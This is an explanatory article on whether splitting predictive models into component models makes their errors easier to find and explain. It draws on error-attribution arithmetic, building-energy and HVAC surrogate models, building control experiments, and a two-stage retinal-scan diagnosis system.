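# Does splitting a predictive model into component models make its errors easier to find and explain?

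## What it means to split a predictor and to locate its errors

A predictive model takes in data about a case and estimates something not yet known, such as how much energy a building will use next year, which disease an eye scan shows, or how warm the climate will be in 2100. There are two broad ways to build one. An end-to-end (or monolithic) model is a single model trained to go straight from the system's inputs to the final answer. The other way is to divide the work among component models. One component estimates an intermediate quantity that a person can read, such as the heat that escapes through a building's walls, another uses that figure to estimate something else, and so on until the last component gives the final answer.

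Each such part is a component, or sub-model. It has its own inputs, its own outputs and a task that its designer intended for it. An interface is the point where one component's output becomes another's input. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studies how to troubleshoot systems whose makers train the components separately, each for a specific problem, and then combine them for one complex task. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) represents a system as a graph without loops, which allows more arrangements than a simple chain. Each point is a model, and each arrow carries one model's output to another. A model is upstream of the models that depend on its output, which are downstream of it.

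The layers and neurons of a neural network trained end to end have their own inputs and outputs, but they are not components in this sense because nobody gave them tasks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of attempts to reverse-engineer trained networks, holds that networks do not naturally divide into these units. Researchers can still divide a trained network into modules, and they usually check the result by measuring test accuracy. But *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) warns that accuracy can hold steady while the divided network behaves inconsistently near the boundaries between classes.

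Designers who choose the parts beforehand know what each part is meant to do, but not necessarily whether it does it. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), an essay on explainable AI that draws on the philosophers Bechtel and Richardson, distinguishes decomposition from localization. Decomposition breaks a mechanism into parts and operations. Localization ties an operation to a particular part and requires evidence that the part performs it, which a label in a diagram does not provide.

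### Reading a part, finding a fault, understanding the whole

Three claims about divided predictors need separate evidence: that people can read the parts, that they can locate a fault, and that they understand the whole. Advocates often combine these claims when they say that the failures of divided predictors are easier to find and explain. Their view is understandable, because someone who sees that the heat-loss figure is absurd knows where to start.

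Existing definitions distinguish understanding a model's parts from understanding the whole model. In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) call a model modular if a person can interpret a meaningful portion of how it works independently of the rest. They use a stricter term, simulatable, for a model whose entire decision process a person can work through in their head. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) note that analysing a model's components requires parts that make sense individually, but not an understanding of the whole model.

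Reading the parts sometimes exposes a fault. Murdoch and colleagues recount a case in which researchers fitted a model to records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, with 46 features each, to predict their risk of death. The model adds up separate terms, one for each feature and some for pairs of features, and a reader can view each term as a curve or a heat map. By reading the terms, the researchers found that asthma lowered the predicted risk. Asthmatic patients also had a lower risk in the data, because they had received aggressive care, but using the term to decide who needs a hospital bed would have been dangerous. The case favoured this approach because the terms add, so each has much the same effect regardless of the others, and because doctors already knew that asthma makes pneumonia worse. Testing the model on the stored records would not have revealed the problem, since the term fitted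 them.

People can often understand a system's parts and still be unable to locate a fault. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026) describes a pipeline of eight AI agents that helps people write prompts, with each agent working from the previous one's output. The pipeline's logs give readable evidence about three of the agents. The paper concedes that no outcome a user would notice can be traced to a particular agent, because the logs record what each agent did but not how the result would have differed if that agent had done something else.

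O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of understanding in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, a paper for climate scientists who are taking up machine learning. Instrumental understanding is knowing how well a model did on a test, such as its error rate. Statistical understanding is having a reason to trust the model based on how its inputs relate to its outputs. For example, if a network that predicts air temperature near the ground relies most on air temperature higher up, that makes physical sense. Component-level understanding is being able to identify a specific part of the model as the cause of erratic behaviour, or as the crucial reason why the model works.

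Locating a fault requires component-level understanding. Most tools for explaining opaque models relate inputs to outputs without examining the model's internals. O'Loughlin and colleagues argue that these tools therefore give only statistical understanding. (They use "component" more loosely than it is used above, for any functional unit of a model's architecture, such as a layer.) They do not equate component-level understanding, which comes in degrees, with understanding the whole model. In a large climate model, the overall behaviour arises from modules interacting while the model runs, which the philosophers Lenhard and Winsberg named fuzzy modularity. O'Loughlin and colleagues suggest that grasping such interactions may be a further kind of understanding that their scheme leaves out.

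### When a fault stays where it started

How easy a fault is to locate depends, then, on how strongly the parts interact. In the classic account, *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions among its subsystems are weak, but not negligible, compared with the interactions within them.

Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. If temperatures at first vary from cubicle to cubicle, after several hours the cubicles within any one room have nearly the same temperature, while the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is close to uniform. Simon concluded that in systems like this, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them "in only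 an aggregate way" in the long run. A room's long-run temperature depends on the overall temperature of the room next door, not on which cubicle there was warm, so one thermometer per room is enough.

An engineer who debugs a predictor part by part hopes that a fault in one component will show at that component's interface, and that its effect on the answer will be about the same whatever the other components are doing. Conventional software comes close to this by design. Wu and colleagues observe that well-designed software modules can change independently, whereas machine-learned models lack an explicit specification of what they are supposed to do and so often become entangled. Components are entangled when the effect of one component's errors depends on the behaviour of the others.

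The analogy is loose in one respect, because Simon's propositions concern how differences even out over time, while a chain of models may run only once. Everything upstream in the chain reaches the answer through the interface. "Weak interaction" must therefore have a different meaning for such a chain, which a small calculation shows.

### A two-stage example

Suppose stage 1 estimates a quantity a, whose true value is 10, as â. Stage 2 estimates a factor k, whose true value is 3, as k̂ and multiplies â by it. The right answer is 30.

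Let â be 12 and k̂ be 2.5. The system returns 12 × 2.5 = 30, which is correct, although stage 1 is 20% above its correct value of 10 and stage 2 is about 17% below its correct value of 3. These are compensating errors, meaning errors in different components that partly or wholly cancel in the final output. Correcting only stage 1 changes the output to 10 × 2.5 = 25, and correcting only stage 2 changes it to 12 × 3 = 36, so either correction alone makes the output worse.

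Ordinary training can produce errors that cancel. If engineers fit stage 2 to data while stage 1 is returning 12, a good fitting procedure will find the factor that gives the right answer, which is 2.5. Nushi and colleagues describe components tuned to suppress the mistakes of earlier ones, so that fixing an earlier component causes new failures, an effect they call non-monotonic error. The cancellation can also fail on other inputs. If stage 1 always returns a value 2 too high, then when a is 20 the system returns 22 × 2.5 = 55 instead of 60.

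Now let k̂ be 3.5, with â still 12. The system returns 42, an error of 12, which splits as follows:

âk̂ − ak = (â − a)k + (k̂ − k)a + (â − a)(k̂ − k) = 6 + 5 + 1

Of the total error of 12, stage 1 would produce 6 if stage 2 were perfect, and stage 2 would produce 5 if stage 1 were perfect. The remaining 1 arises only because both stages are wrong, so it cannot be assigned to either one alone. In a pipeline, Simon's weak interaction means that this interaction term is small. Here it is a twelfth of the total, so the two stages are nearly decomposable for errors of this size.

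An engineer who corrects the stages one after the other will nevertheless charge that 1 to somebody. Whichever stage goes first collects it.

| Order of correction | Output | Charged to stage 1 | Charged to stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, then stage 2 | 42 → 35 → 30 | 7 | 5 |
| Stage 2, then stage 1 | 42 → 36 → 30 | 6 | 6 |
| Average of both orders | | 6.5 | 5.5 |

Bank analysts have the same problem when they forecast credit losses by multiplying the outputs of several models, such as one for the probability of default and one for the share of the loan lost in a default. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites*, illustrate it with a model of sales as price times volume. The true price and volume are 1 and 10, but the models predict 2 and 16, so predicted sales are 32 and actual sales are 10. Correcting price first attributes 16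 of the gap of 22 to price and 6 to volume, while correcting volume first attributes 10 to price and 12 to volume. With errors this large, the interaction term is 6, and the order of correction determines which model looks worse.

Their remedy is to average over all orders, which gives the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing (2022), in *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes*, derive a short formula that covers the two-stage case. Each stage's share is the change in its factor times the average of the other factor's two values, so stage 1 gets 2 × 3.25 = 6.5 and stage 2 gets 0.5 × 11 = 5.5. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) explains that the Shapley value is the only rule that meets certain fairness conditions, including that the shares add up to the total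 and that a part gets nothing if it never makes a difference. The Shapley value also handles compensating errors. Estimates of 12 and 2.5 give shares of +5.5 and −5.5, which sum to the observed error of zero and show that both stages are wrong.

The average is still a convention for dividing up the interaction, and it can mislead someone who wants to know what to fix. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), on failures of language-model agents, considers a failure that happens only if two steps both go wrong. Testing each step while the other stays bad makes each look fully responsible, so the blame adds up to about 2. Testing each step while rerunning the other afresh makes both look irrelevant. The Shapley value assigns half the blame to each step, which is fair but doesn't show that fixing either one alone would have prevented the whole failure.

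The computation required is a further limit, because an exact calculation for n parts takes up to 2ⁿ runs of the system, or 1,024 for ten parts. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, add that every mixture of old and new parts has to run and be meaningful, and that the result depends on how the analyst groups the parts.

### Five measures and what each can prove

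Researchers have used different measures to test whether splitting a predictor reveals its errors. The simplest is interface accuracy, which is how closely the values at an interface match the true values of the quantity they represent. It can show whether a component is doing its job, but on its own it is weak evidence about the final answer. In the worked example, stage 1 is off by 20% both when the system is exactly right and when it returns 42. The measure also requires knowing the true intermediate value, and sometimes no such value exists. Mei and Lin point out that a lender observes the loss given default only on loans that default.

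The substitution test comes closer to showing which component caused an error. An investigator replaces one component's output with the correct value, reruns everything downstream and records how the final output changes. Nushi and colleagues, who had people supply the corrections by hand, require that the components have clearly defined inputs and outputs and that humans can interpret them. An end-to-end model with no readable interface doesn't meet the second requirement.

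A substitution that improves the answer locates a bottleneck, but one that changes nothing is much harder to interpret. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) shows this with an investment agent in a simulated market that switches between hidden states (bull, stagnation, crisis). A detector infers the current state, a generator draws possible future returns to match it, and an allocator picks the portfolio. The detector was poor, yet giving the generator the true state moved the agent's Sharpe ratio, its return relative to its volatility, by 0.041 with a margin of 0.153 either way, which is no detectable change. The generator could have masked any benefit from the correct state, because it preserved only 29% of the true difference in average returns between bull and crisis states. Bypassing the generator did recover the lost value. Alzahrani therefore records the generator as a bottleneck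 and the detector's role as unresolved.

Neither of these measures tests whether a method can find a fault whose location is already known. For most real failures nobody knows the true location, and Molnar and colleagues make the general point that the true explanation of a model's behaviour is not available to score against. Some researchers therefore break a system on purpose and check whether the method identifies the part they broke. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026), a paper on failures of financial agents, describes such tests on systems that answer questions by retrieving documents in several steps. The experimenters corrupt the facts at a chosen step, let the rest run, and check whether that step can be identified from the record afterwards. A method that passes can find faults like the planted ones, but natural faults may be subtler or come in pairs. *CausalLoss-Fin* also cites a benchmark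 whose makers argue that a failure among several agents often has more than one plausible attribution, so a single official answer is an artefact of the test. The failure of the system that returned 42 also has more than one plausible attribution.

Another measure is whether people can tell from the intermediate outputs that the system is about to fail. There is some reason to doubt that readable parts help with this, even though they seem designed for it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants worked with models that behaved identically and differed only in how many inputs they had and whether their workings were visible. People who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting its output. They were no better at following it when doing so was beneficial, and visible workings made people worse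 at noticing and correcting a sizable mistake, apparently because they had too much to look at. The experiments tested transparent models rather than chains of components, so they only suggest that chains might have the same problem. A good score on this measure also depends on the particular readers, their knowledge and the display, as well as on the model. For example, someone who reads "12" at the first interface can recognize the error only if they already know that the figure should be nearer 10.

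The repair test consists of changing the blamed component and seeing whether the whole system improves. This result matters most to anyone maintaining a predictor, but it does not establish where the fault was. If only stage 1 is wrong, and the system returns 12 × 3 = 36, lowering the factor in stage 2 to 2.5 gives the correct answer, 30. The repair improves the system by changing a component that had nothing wrong with it, which leaves two errors that compensate for each other. A correct diagnosis can also lead to a harmful repair. Wu and colleagues use the term "self-defeating improvement" for a change that makes one model better and a model downstream of it worse, even after engineers retrain the downstream model.

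Wu and colleagues found that improving one component made the results worse in a system that detects cars and pedestrians from a pair of cameras. One component estimates disparity, the shift in an object's position between the left and right images. The system uses disparity to work out distances, which its detectors then use. When the true disparities replaced the estimates, one car detector's score rose from 39.91 to 68.06, so a substitution test would identify disparity estimation as a serious bottleneck. But when Wu and colleagues put in a better disparity model, which cut the average error from 1.28 to 1.21, the car detector's score fell slightly, from 39.91 to 38.75. The likely reason, they suggest, is that the new model was more accurate on nearby objects but less accurate on distant ones, and most cars are far away.

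The score of the matching pedestrian detector fell even further, from 34.42 to 27.64, although the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new disparity model was more accurate. The detector had been trained on pedestrians at every distance, and the far ones looked noisier with the new model. When the researchers trained the detector on nearby pedestrians only, switching to the new disparity model upstream raised its score from 30.53 to 34.20.

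## Building energy demand predicted part by part

Architects usually settle a building's shape early in a project, and that shape affects energy use for as long as the building stands. They can estimate energy use with a simulator such as EnergyPlus, which solves physical equations for the heat moving in and out of a building over a year. Simulating every idea takes too long, so researchers train machine-learning models on completed simulations. These surrogate models imitate the simulator and estimate a new design's energy use almost instantly.

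Most surrogates are monolithic and take a fixed list of numbers describing the building. Such a list suits buildings of one general form, but has no natural place for the extra walls of an L-shaped block or a second roof halfway up. In *Component-based machine learning for performance prediction in building design*, Geyer and Singaravel (2018) proposed training a separate model for each kind of building component, so that engineers could reuse the models in other designs. In *Explainable AI for Engineering Design*, Geyer, Singh and Chen (2021, last revised 2024) argue that this approach also makes predictions easier to explain, because the component models pass each other quantities that engineers already use.

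### From one wall to a year's energy

Their system has nine components on three levels. On the first level, five small neural networks estimate the heat that passes through walls, windows, floors and roofs, and the heat carried by air leaking through the building's shell. Three networks on the second level estimate how much heating, cooling and lighting each zone (a space that the simulator treats as a single room) needs. A final network converts those needs into annual energy demand. The researchers train each network separately on the simulator's values for that component. To predict a new building's energy demand, they connect copies of the trained networks to match the building's structure, so a building with twelve walls uses the wall network twelve times.

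One storey's wall in the paper's example building is 27.5 metres long and 3.5 metres high. Windows fill 30% of it, leaving about 67 square metres of solid wall. Its u-value is 0.2, so 0.2 watts pass through each square metre for every degree of difference between inside and outside. When it is 20 degrees colder outside, the wall loses roughly 67 × 0.2 × 20 = 268 watts. The wall network instead predicts heat flow from the area, orientation and u-value, using what it learned from simulations that also reflect sunshine and changing weather.

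The network uses numbers scaled for training rather than physical units. At the interface, the method converts the output back into watts so that an engineer can interpret it, then rescales it for the next network.

The network for the zone's heating load predicts that load in watts from the heat flows through the wall, windows, floor, roof and leaks. Its other inputs are the floor area, the heat capacity of the interior, the heat from lights and equipment, the operating hours and the number of occupants. The final network predicts energy use in kilowatt-hours per year from the heating, cooling and lighting loads and the efficiency of the boiler and other heating and cooling equipment.

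### Accuracy on unfamiliar shapes

Geyer and colleagues trained the components on 1,000 simulated box-shaped buildings. They tested the system on 300 buildings with random shapes and on 300 variants of a more complex design, which had a roof at an intermediate level, unlike any training building. On the random shapes, the mean absolute percentage error (the average size of the error as a percentage of the true value) was 3.76% for the component system and 5.88% for a monolithic network. On the complex design, it was 4.96% for the component system and 12.72% for the monolithic network, which underestimated the energy demand.

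The likely reason is that an unfamiliar building can consist of familiar parts. A roof halfway up a building, for example, can have an ordinary area and u-value, so its inputs to the roof network are like those of any other roof. Splitting also yields more training examples, since every building has several walls. *Utilizing Domain Knowledge* (Chen, Singh and Geyer, 2023), a follow-up with 5,000 box-shaped buildings, uses 1.56 million hourly training records for whole buildings and 21.84 million for walls and windows.

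However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting. The component system also had a fuller description of the building's shape, and either the split or the description could account for some of its advantage. The monolithic network received the floor area, the number of floors, the proportion of window on each side and a compactness figure (the ratio of volume to façade area), but no list of the individual walls and roofs.

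In the master's thesis *Using surrogate models to analyze the impact of geometry*, Bhatta (2021) converted 38,000 real apartment floor plans into simulated buildings and described their shape with up to 20 measurements. With this better information, the monolithic models were more accurate than every version built from parts. However, the test buildings came from the same collection as the training buildings, so the thesis did not repeat the hardest part of the earlier experiment, predicting a kind of structure absent from the training data.

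### Why a whole can score higher than its parts

These studies mostly report accuracy as R², which compares a model's errors with those of a crude rule that always guesses the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences between the true values and their average)

A perfect model scores 1, the crude rule scores 0, and a model worse than the crude rule scores below 0. On the complex design, Geyer and colleagues' component system scored 0.94 and the monolithic network scored 0.71. At the interfaces, R² was 0.92 to 0.99 for the parts of the building's shell and 0.78 to 0.93 for the zones, so the full system scored higher than any of the zone estimates it depends on.

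The predicted total can score higher than the predicted parts when the parts' true values rise and fall together but their errors do not. Suppose one network predicts heat loss through the walls and another predicts loss through the roof. Across the test buildings, each true loss has a variance of 1 and each network's errors have a variance of 0.2, so both networks score 1 − 0.2/1 = 0.8. If the two losses are perfectly correlated, because larger buildings lose more heat through both, their sum has a variance of 4. If the errors are unrelated to each other, their sum has a variance of only 0.4. The total therefore scores 1 − 0.4/4 = 0.9.

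The same two networks could have a far lower R² on other buildings. If all the test buildings have the same volume, the low, wide ones have more roof and less wall, so the two losses move in opposite directions. With a correlation of −0.8, their sum has a variance of only 0.4. The errors are the same as before, but R² for the total is 1 − 0.4/0.4 = 0.

R² values for different quantities are not directly comparable, because each depends on how much that quantity varies across the test buildings. R² values of 0.78 for a zone's load and 0.94 for annual energy do not show that the zone network is the main source of error, or that a later network corrected its errors. The final network in the building system also receives equipment efficiencies directly, so it can account for some of the variation in energy use without using the zone predictions.

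The follow-up by Chen and colleagues shows that the scores of the components and the whole system can be only loosely related. They predicted hourly heating load over thirteen January days in Munich and trained the models on smaller and smaller samples. With 15,600 records, the four component types they report scored 0.94 to 0.98 on box-shaped buildings, but the whole system scored 0.88. On the more complex designs, the wall-and-window component's score fell from 0.98 to 0.82, while the whole system's score rose slightly to 0.90. The monolithic model scored higher than the component system on both, with 0.95 on the box-shaped buildings and 0.94 on the complex designs.

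With only 195 records, the wall-and-window component scored −0.04 on the complex designs, which means it had learned nothing useful about them. The full component-based model still scored 0.63, against 0.39 for the monolithic model. Chen and colleagues present this as robustness, which it is for someone who needs an estimate from very little data. It is less helpful for finding faults, because a component can fail completely while the system still outperforms the alternative. Comparing the component's output with the simulator's values exposed the failure, but did not show how much of the system's remaining error came from that component, because the others had weakened too. The roof component's score, for example, fell from 0.87 to 0.69 when the sample shrank from 390 records to 195. A substitution test, feeding the simulator's true wall and window flows into the next level, would have helped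 to determine the wall-and-window component's share of the error, but the paper reports none.

Bhatta found an even larger mismatch in a system that estimates a building's energy use per square metre. One part makes the estimate from the building's shape, another makes it from the envelope (the insulation and windows), and a further step combines the two estimates. In the best version, both parts were trained on buildings that varied in shape and envelope. The shape part scored 0.091 and the envelope part 0.880, yet the combination scored 0.978. The shape part could score this low without being faulty, because much of the variation in energy use came from the envelope, about which it had no information.

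In another version, the shape part learned from buildings with identical envelopes, and the envelope part learned from variants of one square building. The parts scored 0.982 and 0.973, but the combined score was 0.883, so an engineer who checked each part separately would have missed the problem. One possible cause is the rule for combining the parts, which multiplies the envelope estimate by a factor for shape and so assumes that better insulation saves the same proportion of energy in buildings of every shape. Another is that the share of wall taken up by windows varied in the test buildings but not in either training set. Adding that variation to the square building's data did not solve the problem, as the resulting system scored 0.815.

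| Study and test | R² of the parts | R² of the whole | R² of the monolithic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geyer and colleagues, complex design | 0.78 to 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Chen and colleagues, boxes, 15,600 records | 0.94 to 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Chen and colleagues, complex designs, 195 records | −0.04 to 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Bhatta, parts trained on shared data | 0.091 and 0.880 | 0.978 | 0.993 |
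| Bhatta, parts trained on separate data | 0.982 and 0.973 | 0.883 | 0.993 |

### From readable interfaces to explanations

Geyer and colleagues evaluated explainability in two ways. They compared the interface values with the simulator's, which produced the R² figures above, and they checked whether patterns at the interfaces matched what engineers already know. Designs with low energy use tended to have larger windows that let in more solar heat, and they lost less heat through the roof and leaks, which is the familiar strategy of passive solar design. The hourly values also made sense. Heat flow through the east walls peaked on July mornings, and the cooling load jumped after the cooling system had been off for the weekend.

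Explanations like these help a designer understand why a building uses so much energy, but they do not directly explain why a prediction is wrong. A large predicted heat flow through the east wall could result from a poor wall or from an inaccurate network for that wall. The researchers did not plant faults in the components to test whether users could find them, or how quickly. Their evidence supports the claim that people can read the parts and that the parts are mostly accurate. This could plausibly make faults easier to find, but the researchers did not test it.

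The simulator also made the interface check unusually easy, because it supplies a true value for every heat flow in every building. Real buildings seldom have sensors that measure the heat passing through each wall. The researchers compared their simulator model with two years of measurements from an office in Munich. The measured demand for heating and cooling was 43.97 megawatt-hours a year, and the simulated demand was 43.98. These totals are very close, but they cover only one building, and they could also match if errors in the individual heat flows cancelled out.

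Another difficulty is that information in the component system flows only one way, from the shell to the zones to the equipment, so the wall network receives no information about the room behind the wall. In a real building, the heat lost through a wall depends on the indoor temperature, which depends on the heating system and the sun coming through the windows. Geyer and colleagues acknowledge that the one-way design cuts some feedback loops, but they argue from their accuracy results that losing them matters less than being able to adapt the model to each design. They may well be right for annual energy. Diagnosis is harder, though, because an error at the wall's interface may come from information that the wall network never received, and retraining the network on the same inputs would not remove such an error.

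### Heating and cooling equipment

*HVAC System Performance Modeling Using Component-Based Machine Learning* (Nabavi, Saluz and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to heating, ventilation and air-conditioning systems. It uses one set of models for the zones' needs, a second for the equipment that distributes heat, and a third for the equipment that supplies it. R² was 0.99 for the zones' peak heating demand, 0.98 for the supply equipment, and lowest, at 0.87, for a measure of how readily the distribution equipment transfers heat. The abstract claims "better error tracking" than with a monolithic model, but the figures it gives are accuracy scores for the parts, which do not test whether anyone can track an error through them.

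Feedback is harder to leave out of a model of a heat pump, because refrigerant circulates through a compressor, two heat exchangers and a valve and then returns to the start, so each component affects all the others. Vaziri, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Deep Learning Framework for Vapor-Compression HVAC Systems*, trained models of these components separately and then connected them in a loop. They warn that if engineers simply connect imperfect models, small errors in pressure or flow can travel round the circuit and make the simulation "blow up". To prevent this, they solve equations at each junction that force mass and energy to balance. The assembled model was tested against a detailed simulator on two heat-pump designs, and its average error was at most 2.15% on any variable.

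Vaziri and colleagues argue that monolithic models obscure failures, whereas in a modular system engineers can see each component's errors and retrain only the component that needs it. This is a reasonable expectation when an engineer tests a component alone, but errors may be harder to trace inside the running loop. The junction equations adjust shared values, such as pressure, until the components' predictions are compatible. If one component is wrong, the adjustment changes its neighbours' inputs, and their outputs can then look wrong too. The mechanism that keeps the whole system stable could therefore spread signs of a fault around the circuit.

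### Tests in measured buildings

Researchers have since tested divided models in real buildings rather than simulated ones. Von Krannichfeldt, Orehounig and Fink (2025), in *Combining physics-based and data-driven modeling for building energy systems*, compared four ways of combining a physical model with a machine-learned one. The best method on average trained a neural network to predict the difference between the physical model's prediction and the measurements. The results varied with the type of room, and accuracy improved with better documentation and more sensors. To explain the predictions, they used a version of the Shapley value that allows for correlated inputs. It can show how much the combined model relies on the physical simulation, but this does not establish whether the physical or the learned model caused an error.

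*Modularized Neural Network Incorporating Physical Priors for Smart Building Control* (Jiang and Dong, 2024) compares two neural networks that predict room temperature for a controller that runs heating and cooling. One is monolithic, and the other has separate modules for heat from outside, heat from people and appliances, and heat added or removed by the equipment. In a simulated house, the monolithic network was more accurate, with an average error of 0.36 °C against 0.75 °C for the modular one. But it wrongly predicted that more cooling would make the room warmer, so a controller using it left the cooling off in summer. On the example day, the temperature strayed from the comfort range by a total of 89 degree-hours under that controller, compared with 0.57 under one using the modular network.

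The result is a good reason not to judge a model by accuracy alone, but it is not clear evidence for splitting, because Jiang and Dong had also constrained the modular network's weights so that extra cooling could never raise the predicted temperature. In the group's later experiments, modular networks without this constraint violated the physics, and those with it never did. Separate modules make it convenient to constrain the equipment's effect and leave the rest free, but the constraint is what guarantees that predictions respond in the right direction. It does not guarantee that the response is large enough. One version of the modular network predicted temperature more accurately and always responded in the right direction, but its module for the equipment's effect was so weak that predictions barely changed when the cooling went from minimum to maximum.

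Those later experiments took place in a student office full of sensors. Jiang, Wang and Dong (2025), in *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, again found the monolithic network slightly more accurate, with an error of 0.38 °C against 0.41 °C for the modular one. They used the modular network as a simulator to train a controller by trial and error, and then used the controller to run the office. Two faults then occurred that nobody had introduced deliberately.

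On 11 February 2025 the system kept cooling the office even though the room had not reached its upper temperature limit. Jiang and colleagues traced the problem to the building model, which was overestimating the room's temperature. The students had moved out, and since January heat lamps had simulated the heat from people and their equipment, but the model had been trained on older data. The researchers retrained it on data from the period with the lamps and updated the controller.

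The researchers found the cause, but the modules seem to have helped little in the search. They explained it using what they knew about the room's history and a comparison of predicted and measured temperatures. Heat from people and lamps had no interface of its own, because a single module handled occupancy, weather and time of day together. The researchers mention that designers could divide that module further. They retrained the building model as a whole, so we can't tell from the repair which module was at fault. They also changed the controller, so we can't fully separate the model's role from the controller's.

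The second fault allowed a cleaner test. On 11 March the office was too warm, but the controller shut the cooling off. Jiang and colleagues blamed the controller, which had been trained on about a month of winter data that included no such warm weather. This time they kept the building model and retrained only the controller, using all the historical data. On three example days afterwards, the room temperature stayed close to its upper limit, as intended. The weather differed before and after the change, and nobody ran the old controller alongside the new one. Still, this is the closest these building studies come to testing a repair, and the split that helped was between the building model and the controller, not within the building model.

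## Eye disease diagnosed in two stages

A medical system allowed a better-controlled repair test than the one in the student office. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that analyses eye scans and recommends how urgently a patient needs to see a specialist. The AI company DeepMind developed it with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London.

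The scans come from optical coherence tomography (OCT), which measures how near-infrared light reflects off the tissues at the back of the eye. Each scan is a three-dimensional picture of a patch about 6 millimetres square around the macula, the part of the retina that gives sharp central vision. The scanner used for the training data records each scan as 128 slices.

### From scan to map to referral

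The first component, a segmentation network, gives every point in the scan one of 15 labels. The labels cover normal anatomy, signs of disease, such as fluid inside the retina, and flaws in the image, such as a blink. To train the network, ophthalmologists labelled about three slices by hand in each of 877 scans.

The second component, a classification network, receives the map but not the scan. It estimates probabilities for four referral decisions (urgent, semi-urgent, routine or observation only) and for ten diagnostic labels. It was trained on maps that the first network had produced from 14,884 scans, each paired with the patient's diagnosis and the correct referral.

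This division separates variation in how scanners render the same tissue from variation in how the same disease appears across patients. A single network has to learn both together.

De Fauw and colleagues tested the system on 997 new patients, using later medical records to establish the correct referral. It was wrong for 55 of them, or 5.5%. The best two of eight human experts had error rates of 6.7% and 6.8% when they saw only the scan. The researchers also trained a single network to go straight from the scan to the referral. Its error rate was 5.5% too, so splitting the task made no measurable difference to accuracy on the original scanner.

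### Five maps of the same eye

Parts of a scan can be too unclear for anyone to tell which tissue they show. The researchers therefore trained five copies of the segmentation network, each with different random starting values and a different order of training examples. The copies tend to label clear areas the same way and ambiguous areas differently. Five copies of the classification network then classify each of the five resulting tissue maps, and the system averages the 25 results.

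Suppose three maps show fluid and two do not, and the classifiers assign a probability of disease of 0.9 to each of the first three and 0.2 to each of the other two. The average is (3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.2) / 5 = 0.62, so the diagnosis reflects the uncertainty about the tissue.

A clinician can scroll through the slices, compare the labels with the scan and switch between the five maps. De Fauw and colleagues describe a failure in which clouding in the eye weakened the signal, and some of the networks wrongly mapped a partial hole in the macula. As a result, the system did not clearly classify the eye as either normal or needing a routine referral. Someone looking at the map could see that the scan was only dim where the networks had mapped a hole, and disregard the finding.

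In a harder case, the system recommended an urgent referral for an 84-year-old man because of possible abnormal blood vessels, but his records supported a routine one. The map showed material under the retina that suggested such vessels had grown there in the past. A clinician can guess that this finding prompted the urgent recommendation, but needs other information to decide whether the recommendation was mistaken.

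The labels make this kind of check more specific than highlighting alone. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (2025) describes a single model for diabetic eye disease that highlights suspicious regions. When two clinicians examined the regions behind one false alarm, one saw opacities in the gel that fills the eye and the other saw inflammatory cells. The highlighting showed where the suspicious area was but not what the model had taken it for.

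### A different scanner

All the training scans had come from a Topcon device. De Fauw and colleagues next ran the system on 116 patients' scans from a Heidelberg Spectralis, which produces higher-contrast pictures. The system recommended the wrong referral for 46.6% of these patients. The segmentation network had labelled the unfamiliar-looking structures as extra retinal layers. In the example shown in the paper, its five copies produced five very different maps.

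The researchers collected another 152 scans from the Spectralis, and ophthalmologists labelled 527 slices by hand. The researchers retrained the segmentation network on these scans and the original 877, using 112 further Spectralis scans to choose its settings. They also gave the network separate first layers for each device, so that it could adjust for differences in how their scans looked. They did not change the classification network.

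The error rate fell to 3.4%, or 4 of the 116 patients. With so few patients, the difference from the 5.5% on the original scanner is not statistically significant. Five retina specialists, who also had a photograph of the retina and clinical notes, each made two to four errors on the same group.

The improvement in this repair test is unlikely to come from new segmentation errors that offset the classifier's mistakes. The segmentation network learned to match hand-drawn labels, and its training examples contained no referral decisions from which it could have learned to compensate for the classifier.

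The repair worked partly because the map represents findings such as fluid under the retina in the same way whichever scanner is used. What the classifier had learned from 14,884 cases therefore still applied. The repair could still have failed, because the classifier had trained on maps from the old segmentation network and might have adapted to that network's recurring errors. In the car-detection system that Wu and colleagues studied, a better upstream model made the detectors worse. The low error rate after the repair suggests that the eye classifier did not depend much on the old network's errors.

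It also helped that an ophthalmologist can label the map by hand, marking the tissues in a slice without knowing what later happened to the patient. Collecting correct referrals takes more work because someone has to establish the final diagnosis from clinical records. The researchers needed no new training scans with referral labels for the second device.

The experiment is stronger evidence about repairing a fault than about finding one, because De Fauw and colleagues knew where to look before anything went wrong. They had designed the system so that a change of scanner would affect the first stage, and they chose the Spectralis because its scans looked so different. They report results for the single network only on the original scanner, so we don't know how many new scans it would have needed to recover.

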